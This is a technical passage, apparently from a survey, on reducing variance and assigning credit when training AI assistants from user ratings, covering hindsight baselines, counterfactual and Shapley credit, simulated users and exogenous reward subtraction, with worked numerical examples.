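An outage log is clearly exogenous, but most of what a system learns after an answer is not. The user's next message is an obvious candidate for a better baseline because it often shows whether the user is annoyed. Suppose users write a warm message (T = 1) after every better answer and a cool one (T = 0) after every plain answer, and give 0.4 stars more when they feel warm. The answer then affects the rating only through the tone.

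A baseline that predicts the rating from X, Z and T learns 3 + X + Z + 0.4T. Subtracting this prediction from the rating leaves only the noise e, which averages zero after either answer, so the expected gradient is 0 and the agent learns nothing.

| Baseline | Expected gradient | Average of (R − b)² | Variance of the gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 + X | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.125 |
| 3.2 + X + Z | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.0625 |
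| 3 + X + Z + 0.4T | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The failure is visible in the baseline's averages, which are 3.4 after better answers and 3.0 after plain ones, but not in the two usual measures of quality. The variance is the same with and without the tone, and the baseline that uses the tone predicts ratings better, so a team that selects baselines by prediction error would choose the one that prevents learning. Comparing the averages is simple with two kinds of answer but harder with free text, where almost every answer is different.

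Tone can also mediate the effects of earlier replies, which raises further questions that a later section takes up.

### Learning a summary that hides the action

The next message may still contain useful information. A user who writes "thanks, that fixed it, but your site was down all morning" reveals both that the answer worked and that the site was down. Ideally, the baseline would use the information about the outage and ignore whether the answer worked.

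Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to make this separation. It reads the whole episode, including what happened after the action, and produces a summary Φ. The system then subtracts V(s, Φ), the return expected from the state and the summary. The training objective is to

minimise E[(G − V(s, Φ))²], subject to Φ containing almost no information about the action given the state.

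1. The hindsight network computes Φ from the episode.
2. The value network predicts the return from s and Φ. Its squared error pushes Φ towards whatever predicts the return, including the action.
3. A classifier h tries to guess the action from s and Φ.
4. A penalty pushes the hindsight network to make the classifier's guesses no better than the policy's own probabilities. The penalty is Σₐ π(a | s) · [log π(a | s) − log h(a | s, Φ)], which is zero when Φ does not help the classifier.
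5. The policy learns from G − V(s, Φ).

If Φ is exactly independent of the action given the state, the gradient is unbiased, by the argument above. Mesnard and colleagues also prove that the average squared gap between the return and the baseline is no larger with V(s, Φ) than with V(s). The average squared gap with V(s, Φ) equals E[G²] − E[V(s, Φ)²], and E[V(s, Φ)²] is at least as large as E[V(s)²] because V(s, Φ) is based on more information.

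They also correct for summaries that contain information about the action by multiplying the baseline by π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ). This removes the bias as long as Φ does not rule out any action the policy could have taken. The tone in the table rules one out, so the correction cannot remove its bias. If the tone instead matches the answer 75% of the time and has no effect of its own on the rating, the correction brings the expected gradient back to 0.1 but raises the variance to 1.02. Most of this variance comes from multiplying a baseline of about 3.2 by factors of 0.67 and 2. Subtracting 3.2 + X + Z before applying the correction reduces the variance to 0.066, which is still slightly higher than ignoring the tone would give.

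Their clearest experiment is a game with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collects ten apples in the second and earns 1 point for opening a door in the third if it has the key. The apples are all worth 1 point in some episodes and 10 in others, at random. An agent that collects all the apples but never the key scores 10 or 100, so a baseline computed in the first room is 55. Picking up the key then appears to be worth +46 when apples are worth 10 points and −44 when they are worth 1, while leaving it appears to be worth +45 or −45. A baseline that accounts for the value of the apples gives 1 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it.

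The ordinary method needed around 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, whereas the hindsight baseline solved the task quickly and consistently. When apples were always worth 1 point, the two methods did equally well. Two versions of an earlier method, hindsight credit assignment, did worse than the hindsight baseline in both games. That earlier method measures how much more likely the action is once the outcome is known, and Mesnard and colleagues suggest that it performs poorly when its learned estimate of this probability is inaccurate.

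In another test, a single episode combined up to six tasks with rewards between 2 and 100. Agents trained with the hindsight baseline solved all six within 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, agents trained with the ordinary method had learned only the two tasks with the largest rewards. Learning from ratings is similar in that the action's effect is small compared with everything else in the return. But these tests used small simulated worlds in which the relevant luck, such as the value of an apple, is plainly visible in the episode.

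When luck is not recorded separately, the system can infer it only from the rating, which requires knowing the answer's effect. Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline may use an exact model's best estimate of hidden causes. In the example without an outage log, such a model would subtract the answer's known effect and then attribute half of what remains unexplained to the outage, because Z and e have the same variance. If the model wrongly assumes that the answer has no effect, it also attributes half of the answer's 0.4 stars to the outage, and the expected gradient falls to 0.05.

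### When the constraint holds only approximately

Exact independence is hard to achieve, so the method allows a small tolerance in the penalty. Mesnard and colleagues studied the consequences in a task where the agent must match a number between −10 and 10. The reward is the negative squared error plus random noise, and after acting, the agent sees a scrambled mixture of the number, its own action and the noise.

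The hindsight baseline clearly beat the ordinary method when noise was strong. It did worse with very little noise than with more, because its summary still contained some information about the action, so the agent attributed part of its own success to chance. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse. In the extreme case, the agent attributes every outcome to luck, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to "learned helplessness".

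Their tolerance in this task was 0.1. In the ratings example, a tone that matches the answer 71% of the time would pass a limit of 0.1 on the penalty. How much credit it removes depends on the role of the tone:

- If the tone is only a sign of the answer and has no effect on the rating, the expected gradient falls from 0.1 to 0.082.
- If the answer's whole effect runs through the tone, the expected gradient falls to 0.

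The classifier detects the same leak in both cases, so a small penalty does not guarantee a small bias. The penalty also requires a good classifier, because one that is too weak to recognise the action in a long message will falsely indicate independence. With ratings, it therefore seems safer to start from variables that there are other grounds to treat as exogenous, such as server logs, and to use a learned summary only where an independent experiment can check the result.

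### Dividing the return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, define luck by treating the environment as a second player, called nature. After the agent chooses an action, nature chooses the next state at random. The advantage of nature's choice is

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a],

which is how much better the next state is than the average next state after that action. The return then splits exactly into

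G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ [A(sₜ, aₜ) + γB(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

where A here stands for the agent's advantage. The three parts are the value of the starting state, the agent's skill and its luck.

Suppose a lenient user (+1) gets a better answer (+0.4) during an outage (−0.5), and the noise is +0.1. The rating is 3 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 4.0. The starting value is 4.2, skill adds 0.2, and luck subtracts 0.4. The user's leniency counts as neither skill nor luck because the system had that information before it acted.

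Luck in this sense can include effects of the agent's own actions, so it differs from exogenous influence. For example, a joke might raise the rating by one star for half of all users and lower it by one star for the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the whole difference counts as luck under the formula, even though the agent chose to tell the joke. If the joke pleases more users than it annoys, the average gain counts as skill.

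Luck defined this way averages zero after every action, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged even though luck depends on the action. To use the tone safely, the system would subtract only the effect of the difference between this user's tone and the average tone after the same answer. In the case where the answer affects the rating only through the tone, and the tone matches the answer 71% of the time, this keeps the gradient at 0.1 and still removes some noise. But it requires an accurate estimate of how the answer changes the average tone. Leaving this change out of the model would again reduce the gradient to zero.

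Pan and Schölkopf learn all three parts together by fitting them to observed returns. For a single rating, this means minimising

E[(R − V̂(s) − Â(s, a) − B̂(s, a, s′))²],

under the constraints that Â averages zero over the policy's actions and B̂ averages zero over the possible next states. The method can learn from actions chosen by an older policy without knowing that policy's probabilities, so it avoids the importance ratios that cause trouble with old ratings. It does need data in which the older policy tried all the relevant actions.

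They tested it on five simplified Atari games with 20 random seeds. In games without randomness, the luck term made no difference. In random games, the agent that estimated both skill and luck scored highest, followed by the one that estimated only skill and then the one that ignored both. To enforce the constraint on luck, they had to train an additional model of how the game moves from one state to the next, which they name as the main limitation. For a chat assistant, the corresponding model would have to predict how users respond to any answer.

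### Hindsight for language agents

Several groups applied hindsight to language-model agents in 2026. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) claims to be the first to do so. It criticises GRPO for comparing every step with the average result from the start of the task, even when the situation has since changed, and it refines each step's credit with a hindsight ratio. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) compares the policy's choices with those that look likely in hindsight. It first groups differently worded actions by intent, because an agent almost never writes the same sentence twice.

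Neither method separates skill from luck by itself. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) makes this objection to the first method, in which a language model reviews the completed episode. If an outage caused the low rating, a model that sees only the conversation and the rating may well attribute the rating to the reply, even if the reply was adequate.

In *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use information from after the action to weight tokens rather than to compute the baseline. Their baseline is the average reward of earlier attempts, which is valid. The model predicts each token once from the preceding text alone and once with the rest of the episode and its result added, and tokens whose prediction changes more receive more weight. These weights depend on what the agent did, so the baseline term no longer has to average to zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge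 this and describe the method as optimising a substitute for the true objective.

They also hide the observation that comes directly after an action, since it could reveal the action. This is sensible but does not ensure independence from the action, because later observations can reveal it too. For example, a user who is pleased with the third answer may still sound pleased two messages later.

With Qwen3-8B, the method used one attempt per task instead of GRPO's eight. It trained 1.21 times as fast as GRPO on maths, 1.46 times as fast on programming and 2.30 times as fast on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. It was more accurate than GRPO on maths and less accurate on the other two. Each result comes from a single training run, so the speed gains are better established than the differences in accuracy.

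Some recent methods compare an action's outcome with that of another action under the same luck, as the next section explains. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search tool always returns the same result for the same query, so the only luck is in the random numbers used to sample the agent's words, which the system can reuse. Compared with independent reruns, this reduced the share of decisions that received credit with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. Average accuracy was 5.3 points higher than with GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter one. The method generated 1.7 times as much text as GRPO, but doubling GRPO's budget gained only 0.7 points, so extra computation explains little of the difference.

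Users cannot be rerun with the same random numbers. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to predict how the observed events would have changed under another action, and use the predicted returns as baselines. They find that this model is easier to learn than an ordinary simulator when the effects of actions are more predictable than the environment itself. This may be true of ratings, since the better answer in the example always has the same effect and nearly all the variance comes from other sources. But the model must learn that effect from data, and the most direct way to train it requires pairs of outcomes generated with the same randomness, which live users do not provide.

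## Counterfactual baselines

The ideal measure of an answer's credit is the rating it received minus the rating another answer would have received from the same user at the same moment. In the rated-answer example, this means changing A while holding X, Z and e fixed. Suppose a lenient user gives a better answer 4.0 stars during an outage and would have given a plain answer 3.6. The difference is exactly 0.4, and it is the same for every other user, so one comparison would measure what otherwise takes hundreds of ratings to estimate.

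We observe only the rating for the action taken, so the rating the reference action would have received has to come from a rerun, a simulator or a learned model. The comparison's usefulness depends on the reference action and on how many of the circumstances stay the same.

### Difference rewards

Counterfactual baselines go back to research on large systems of agents that share one goal, such as the routers in a communication network. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer asked which rewards for each agent would lead to a high score for the whole system. In a large system, an agent learns little from the shared score, because that score mostly reflects what the other agents did.

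*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* instead rewards each agent with the change in the shared score compared with a world in which it had “never existed”. The paper's name for this is the wonderful life utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. The more general form is the difference reward, which compares the agent's action with a default action cᵢ:

Dᵢ = r(s, **a**) − r(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, cᵢ)).

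Here **a** is the list of all the agents' actions, and **a**₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i's action. The second term does not depend on agent i's action, so any change in that action that raises Dᵢ raises the shared reward by the same amount.

This does not guarantee that the team finds the best solution. When no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the shared score is at a critical point, which may not be its maximum. For example, if a retriever starts fetching tables, the score does not improve until the writer learns to use them.

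### The COMA baseline

Difference rewards usually require one extra simulation per agent, and a good default action can be hard to choose. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both problems with a method called COMA. They train one model, the critic, to predict the shared return Q for any combination of actions. The baseline for agent i is the average prediction over the actions it might have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

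Aᵢ = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) · Q(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, a′)),

where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′, and hᵢ is what agent i has observed.

With a single agent, **a**₋ᵢ is empty and hᵢ is the state. The formula becomes

A = Q(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s) · Q(s, a′) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is the ordinary advantage. COMA therefore adds something only when several agents share one rating.

Suppose a router, a retriever and a writer produce one answer. Each independently makes a good or a bad choice with equal probability, and each good choice adds 0.4 stars. The value of the state is then 3.6 + X. If the router chooses well and the other two choose badly, the expected rating is 3.4 + X. With the state value as the baseline, the router gets −0.2 for a good choice. COMA instead uses a baseline of 3.2 + X, the average over the router's two choices with the other components' choices held fixed,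 so the router gets +0.2.

The teammates cause little of the variance in the router's gradient estimate in this example. Adding their actions to the baseline while keeping the observed rating reduces the variance from 0.145 to 0.125. It would take about 13 teammates to cause as much variance as the outage and the noise together. COMA also replaces the observed rating with the critic's prediction, which has the same benefits and risks as the predicted rewards discussed earlier.

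Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. A useful comparison is a variant that had the same kind of critic but subtracted the state value instead of the counterfactual baseline.

| Units on each side | Wins with the state value | Wins with COMA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 76% | 82% |
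| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 39% | 47% |

On average over 35 training runs, COMA won more often in all four scenarios, although a simple hand-written strategy won 63% of the battles in the last one.

COMA is easier to use in StarCraft than in a team of language models for two reasons. Each StarCraft unit has a short list of possible commands, so the critic can evaluate all of them, while a language model has too many possible messages to list. The units also act simultaneously. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the baseline leaves the gradient unbiased because it does not depend on the agent's own action.

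That condition fails when agents work in sequence. If the writer reads what the retriever found, the text depends partly on the retriever's choice. Suppose a good search improves the rating only by improving the text. A critic that changes the search results but holds the text fixed will predict the same rating, and the retriever will get no credit. The text is a mediator, like the tone of the user's next message in the previous section. A valid comparison for the retriever must let the writer respond to the new search results.

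### The choice of reference action

With one agent and all circumstances held fixed, the choice of reference changes the size and even the sign of the credit. The table assumes that both answers are equally likely and that an empty reply would get one star less than a plain answer.

| Reference | Credit for a better answer | Credit for a plain answer | Expected gradient | Variance of the gradient estimate |
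|---|---|---|---|---|
| average over the policy | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| always a plain answer | +0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| always a better answer | 0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| no answer | +1.4 | +1.0 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| the answer the agent did not give | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first four references give the correct gradient because they do not depend on the agent's choice. But comparing with no answer trains the agent poorly. This comparison removes all the leniency, outage and noise, yet its variance is 0.36, almost as high as the 0.375 that remains after subtracting the overall average rating. Both answers also get positive credit, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it just did.

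The last reference doubles the gradient because the baseline changes with the action. With two answers, a lower learning rate compensates for this. With more than two, if the reference is drawn only from the answers the agent did not give, each advantage is divided by 1 − π(a). That multiplies the credit of an answer with probability 0.9 by 10 and that of an answer with probability 0.1 by 1.1. Drawing from the whole policy avoids this distortion, although the credit is zero when the draw repeats the agent's own answer.

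No baseline is neutral for reporting what an agent contributed, as opposed to training it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows this with a small game in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. When the baseline is random behaviour, nearly every step gets similar credit, because all are necessary. When the baseline is a program that heads for the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, since that program would have taken them anyway. A company will likewise get different figures depending on whether it compares a new assistant with last year's model or with no assistant.

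### How much has to stay the same

A simulator that is given the user's leniency but not the outage or the noise must redraw both. The difference in rating between a better and a plain answer is then 0.4 + (Z − Z′) + (e − e′), where Z′ and e′ are the new draws. Its variance is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1.0, twice the 0.5 that remains after subtracting the state-dependent baseline 3.2 + X.

| What the system can hold fixed | Variance after subtracting one simulated rating | Variance after subtracting the exact average given the same information |
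|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| X | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| X and Z | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| X, Z and e | 0 | 0 |

If the original rating and the rerun's rating each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Subtracting the rating from a single rerun therefore gives lower variance than subtracting the exact average rating only if ρ is above one half. Averaging n reruns with independent noise lowers the variance from 2σ² to σ²(1 + 1/n), but never below σ², because the noise in the original rating remains.

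Surio and colleagues, whose search agents can repeat an episode with the same random numbers, prove that sharing those numbers imperfectly reduces precision but causes no bias. They also prove that sharing helps more when effects are small. With independent reruns, the number of comparisons needed to find the sign of an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. If sharing random numbers makes it rare for the worse action to come out ahead, the number grows only with the inverse of the size, so halving the effect doubles the comparisons needed instead of quadrupling them.

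### Teams of language models

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, estimate what each message in a team of language-model agents was worth. Their method, C3, works in four steps:

1. Record everything the agents read and write.
2. Return to the point just before a message and sample several alternatives from the same agent.
3. Let the rest of the team continue from each alternative to the end, several times if the budget allows.
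4. Give each alternative its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

This applies the earlier leave-one-out baseline in the middle of a conversation. Later agents can respond to the new message, so the retriever keeps credit for the text it made possible.

The comparison is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects what follows, or if the system redraws the missing parts from the right distribution. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee when part of the state is hidden. This is the case with a live user, because no system can restore the user's patience to its earlier level.

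Reruns gave much better estimates than a learned critic. With two agents and four continuations per alternative, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 continuations, close to the correlation of 0.73 between two independent references. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29. The team scored 8.28 percentage points higher on a set of maths problems after training with C3 than after training with the stronger of two comparison methods.

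The noise in each estimate has a variance of

σ² · n² / (B · (n − 1)),

where n is the number of alternatives and B is the total number of continuations from that point. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, but more decision points have to share the same budget. If a simulated user ended each run with a rating whose variance was 0.5, estimating the credit of one of four alternatives with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 267 runs.

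An option that takes less computation is to remove an agent and measure how much worse the result gets. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this for pairs in which one agent thinks and the other solves maths problems. It reports frequent improvements, but they vary with the model and the data. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports slightly worse clinical scores with removal than with one shared reward for all agents.

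Chen and colleagues point out that removal measures the value of having the agent at all. It shifts the credit of every message at that point by the same amount, as comparison with an empty reply adds 1.2 to both credits in the example. The order of the messages stays the same, but the shift can add variance. The rerun without the agent can also add noise. Either could explain the radiology result, which the paper attributes to noisy rewards.

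Evidence on multi-agent teams is still limited. *From Reasoning to Agentic* counts only six multi-agent papers among 69 on credit assignment for language models. In the narrower survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), C3 is the only method that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages.

### Sharing credit with Shapley values

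When actions interact, difference rewards computed by changing one action at a time may not add up to the total gain. Suppose an answer gains 0.4 stars only if both the search and the writing are good. Replacing either one with a bad version loses the whole 0.4, so their difference rewards add up to 0.8. If either one alone is enough for the gain and both are good, replacing one changes nothing, so both get zero.

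The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, assigns 0.2 to each in both cases. It replaces the actions one after another, records how much each replacement changes the result, and averages over all possible orders. Li and colleagues apply it to the successive actions of one agent. Let G be the observed return and G_K the return after replacing the actions in a set K with draws from a reference policy. The loss is f(K) = G − G_K, and the credit of action t among N actions is

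φₜ = Σ [|K|! (N − |K| − 1)! / N!] · [f(K ∪ {t}) − f(K)].

The sum runs over all sets K that do not contain t, and |K| is the number of actions in K. The credits add up to the observed return minus the return with every action replaced. With 100 actions there are too many sets to try, so the method samples them. In the main test, it samples one set per episode. During training, the reference policy is the agent's own policy.

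That test, called SkillLuck, lasts 100 steps. The first action leads to one of two branches:

- On the skill branch, the final action decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0.
- On the luck branch, a coin flip decides between 0 and a similar reward, whatever the agent does.

The best policy takes the skill branch and then the right final action. Li and colleagues added random noise to every reward and compared their method with ten others, including the hindsight baseline of Mesnard and colleagues, with 50 runs per condition.

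Without noise, several other methods did as well as the Shapley method or better. With noise of standard deviation 3 in each reward, the Shapley method beat all of them, and REINFORCE and PPO failed. This is a hard test because the noise in the total return has a standard deviation of almost 30, while the skill branch is worth at most 0.5 more than the luck branch. Only these two noise levels appear in the paper's text, although a caption lists five, up to 100.

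In a second test with 100 steps, only the first action mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The Shapley method succeeded in all of its 1,000 runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. The Shapley method needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but each episode required a second simulated run, so it used half as much simulation. In a third test, which used 16 simulated runs per episode, it needed fewer episodes than the alternatives but no less simulation overall.

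Li and colleagues state that these credits give the same expected gradient as the ordinary return. Their proof covers the case where every action is trained on the sum of all the credits. If each action is trained only on its own and later credits, the gradient can have the wrong size. In a two-step version of SkillLuck where the agent chooses each branch half the time, the final action is replaced after the first one in half of the orders. Half of those first replacements lead to the luck branch, where the final action does not matter. On the skill branch, the final action therefore gets only 75% of its true advantage, which would slow learning in this case but not reverse it.

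The method also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and it assumes that luck is independent across states and actions. The simulation reuses the recorded luck only while the state and action match the original episode, and otherwise draws new luck. In the ratings example, changing the answer would redraw the outage and the noise, so the difference would have a variance of 1.0 instead of 0.

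Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit of shared luck with a coin flip worth 100 points and an action worth 1. The return has a variance of 2,500, but comparing returns with and without the action under the same coin flip gives a difference of exactly 1. Under their simulation rule, this works only if the coin is part of the starting state, and an outage would likewise have to be recorded in the state. Cancelled noise is unlikely to explain the whole result in SkillLuck, because under the same rule switching branches changes all the later states and redraws their noise.

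### Simulated users

A language model that simulates the user can rate as many alternative answers as a team wants. The credit for an answer is its simulated rating minus that of an alternative, so if the model overrates every answer by one star, the error cancels. Unequal errors bias the credit by the difference between them, and more simulated ratings do not reduce this bias. For example, if the true difference between a better answer and a plain one is 0.4 stars, but the model overrates the plain answer by 0.5 stars and the better one by 0.2, the credit for the better answer falls to 0.1. If the model overrated the plain answer by 0.5 stars more than the better one, the credit would be −0.1 and training would favor the plain answer.

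*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to real users, compared with 92.7 for people. Simulated ratings were consistently too positive. GPT-5.1 overestimated the overall score by 18% of the rating scale, or about 0.7 stars on a scale from 1 to 5. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

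If simulated users overrated every answer by 0.7 stars, the excess would cancel when one rating is subtracted from another. It is more worrying that Zhou and colleagues found simulated users too cooperative, tending to work around the agent's mistakes instead of objecting. If they are also too forgiving when they rate, they will overrate bad answers more than good ones and make improvements look smaller than they are. The study did not directly measure whether they overrate bad answers more.

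Training can make user simulators more accurate. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tested trained simulators on 909 conversations in which people worked on maths or documents with an assistant and then rated it. At every model size, the trained simulators' ratings correlated better with the real ratings than those of models only prompted to act as users.

A simulator's correlation with real ratings across conversations is a poor measure of how well it assigns counterfactual credit. In the example, a simulator that predicts 3 + X, without using the answer, has a correlation of 0.81 but gives every answer zero credit. One that predicts 3 + 0.4A has a correlation of only 0.16 but gives exactly the right credit.

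Keeping the real rating and using the simulator only for the baseline is safer. The system could have the simulator rate a few answers drawn independently from the policy, then subtract their average from the real user's rating. The simulator's errors then cannot depend on the answer the user saw, so they do not bias the gradient. They can still add variance. A simulator that predicted 3.2 + X perfectly except for overrating everything by 0.72 stars would raise the variance from 0.125 to 0.255. The system could detect and remove this offset by comparing past predictions with real ratings.

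When both ratings in the comparison are simulated, the simulator needs a different check. A team could randomly assign live users to two versions of an assistant and compare the real difference in ratings with the simulated difference. This takes as many real ratings as measuring the effect without a simulator, so it is worth doing only if the simulator's errors are similar for other changes to the assistant.

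## Splitting the reward into exogenous and endogenous parts

Counterfactual comparisons need a rerun, a simulator or a model of how users respond. A simpler option is to predict each reward from exogenous variables alone, subtract the prediction and train the agent on what remains. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) worked out when this is valid, and *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (Trimponias and Dietterich, 2023) extended the theory. The motivating problem was a mobile phone network. A controller can adjust cell tower settings, but the number of customers with poor service depends heavily on where the customers are and what they are doing.

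### The factorisation and the additive reward

Write x for the exogenous variables in the state and y for the endogenous ones. The theory assumes that the probabilities of the next state factor as

P(x′, y′ | x, y, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(y′ | x, y, a).

Neither the action nor y appears in P(x′ | x), so the agent cannot affect x directly or through y. However, x can affect y, as when rain affects a user's mood. In the later paper, y′ may also depend on x′, as when an outage and the annoyance it causes occur in the same step.

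The theory also assumes that the reward is a sum:

R(x, y, a) = R_exo(x) + R_end(x, y, a).

In the rated-answer example, the exogenous reward is 3 + X + Z and the endogenous reward is 0.4A. The outage Z becomes known only after the answer, so it belongs to x′. Trimponias and Dietterich allow the exogenous reward to also depend on x′. The noise e stays in the reward after the subtraction because the system never observes it.

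We can write any reward R as f(x) plus R − f(x), so an additive split always exists when R_end may depend on x in any way, as it may here. Trimponias and Dietterich still call the additive reward the main limitation of their approach, because it is unclear how often real rewards have a part that depends only on exogenous variables. The share of the variance that f(x) accounts for varies between applications, and the Netflix data suggest that this share is much smaller for leniency than the example assumes.

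### Why the value function splits in two

Let V(x, y; h) be the highest expected return from state (x, y) with h steps left, and let R_exo and R_end be the expected exogenous and endogenous rewards. The proof works backwards from the last step.

1. With one step left, the best return is the maximum over actions of R_exo(x) + R_end(x, y, a). The exogenous reward is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum: V(x, y; 1) = R_exo(x) + maxₐ R_end(x, y, a).
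2. Suppose that the value already splits with h − 1 steps left: V(x′, y′; h − 1) = V_exo(x′; h − 1) + V_end(x′, y′; h − 1).
3. With h steps left, the best return is then the maximum over actions of R_exo(x) + R_end(x, y, a) + γE[V_exo(x′; h − 1)] + γE[V_end(x′, y′; h − 1)].
4. The next exogenous state depends only on the present one, so E[V_exo(x′; h − 1)] is also the same for every action. Both exogenous terms move outside the maximum.
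5. The value therefore splits with h steps left too, and by induction for any number of steps.

The two parts are

V_exo(x; h) = R_exo(x) + γE[V_exo(x′; h − 1) | x],

V_end(x, y; h) = maxₐ {R_end(x, y, a) + γE[V_end(x′, y′; h − 1) | x, y, a]}.

The first equation contains no choice of action. The second describes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent receives only the endogenous reward. Only endogenous terms remain inside the maximum, so any optimal policy for the endogenous problem is also optimal for the full problem. Trimponias and Dietterich note that Bray (2019) proved a similar result.

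Suppose a user asks two questions and rates both answers, with no outages and no discount. V_exo is 8 for a lenient user and 4 for a strict one. V_end is 0.8 for both, because the best policy gives each of them two better answers. An agent that learns from the endogenous reward can estimate the 0.8 without averaging out the four-star difference between users.

### Subtracting a badly fitted function

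A real system has to estimate the exogenous reward, and the estimate may be poor. Let f(x) be whatever function it subtracts. The expected return of a policy π then changes from J(π) to

J(π) − E[f(x₀) + γf(x₁) + γ²f(x₂) + …].

No action affects x, so the subtracted term is the same for every policy and doesn't change how the policies rank. This holds even if f doesn't resemble the true exogenous reward.

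If the system gets the sign of leniency wrong and adds X to every rating instead of subtracting it, always giving the better answer still earns 0.4 stars more than always giving the plain one, and the expected policy gradient is still 0.1. But with the flat baseline of 3.2, the variance of the gradient estimate rises from 0.375 to 1.125, so the system needs 1,800 conversations instead of 600 for a standard error of 0.025.

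Trimponias and Dietterich saw this problem in a simulation. After 250 observations, their search had already found nearly the right exogenous variables, but a neural network fitted to so few observations predicted the exogenous reward badly. The agent did barely better than one that learned from the full reward. When they collected 3,000 observations before fitting the network, the agent did as well as one that received the true endogenous reward.

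They also warn that a biased reward estimate may reduce the quality of the learned policy. This is compatible with the invariance, because an error that depends only on exogenous variables slows learning but cannot change which policy is best, while one that depends on the action, or on anything the action affects, can change it. Such errors arise if the system also replaces the endogenous reward with a prediction, or if it wrongly treats a variable as exogenous, a mistake that a later section covers.

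The invariance also holds in some cases where the factorisation fails. Suppose outages depend on how busy the servers are, and the system has not classed server load as exogenous. The next outage then depends on server load as well as the present outage, so P(x′ | x) does not fully describe it. But if the assistant's replies affect neither the load nor the outages, the expected sum of f(x) is still the same for every policy. Trimponias and Dietterich prove this for any variable that the agent's actions do not affect, directly or indirectly.

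### Conversations of different lengths

The proof of the split assumes a fixed number of steps, but a policy can affect how long a conversation lasts. Suppose one policy tends to get two ratings of 3.0 before the user leaves, and another gets a single rating of 3.4. The first policy has the higher full reward, 6.0 to 3.4. If the system subtracts 3.2 from each rating, the totals become −0.4 and +0.2, and the second policy ranks higher.

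The number 3.2 is exogenous, but the agent affects how long the user stays and therefore how many times the system subtracts it. The system can restore the original ranking by treating every conversation as equally long and continuing to subtract 3.2 after the user has left. With two steps for both policies, the totals are −0.4 and −3.0. The designer may not want that ranking, since it rewards the assistant for collecting more ratings as well as for giving better answers.

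Dividing the reward by an exogenous quantity can also make a better style of answer look worse. Suppose lenient and strict users are equally common and the assistant cannot tell them apart. A new style of answer raises strict users' ratings by 0.4 stars and lowers lenient users' ratings by 0.3, an average gain of 0.05. If lenient users' ratings are spread half as widely and the system divides each rating by the user's usual spread, the lenient users' 0.3-star drop counts double. On the strict users' scale, the new style then appears to lower ratings by 0.1 on average.

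### Exogenous variables stay among the policy's inputs

Exogenous variables can still matter to the agent's choices after the exogenous reward is removed. In slides for the 2018 paper, Dietterich and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to drive its owner to work. Most of the travel time depends on other drivers, whom the car does not control, but the car needs to observe the traffic to choose the faster road on a given day.

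Suppose offering a workaround raises the rating by 0.8 stars during an outage and lowers it by 0.4 stars otherwise, because it wastes the user's time. Outages affect half of all conversations. An assistant that receives the outage status before it replies can offer the workaround only when it helps, which gains 0.4 stars on average. Without that information, the best it can do is always offer the workaround, which gains 0.2 stars on average.

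The size of the gain depends on the outage, so this effect belongs to R_end(x, y, a). The system can subtract the general effect of outages on ratings, but it must still show the outage status to the policy. In both papers' experiments, the agent still observes the whole state and only the reward changes.

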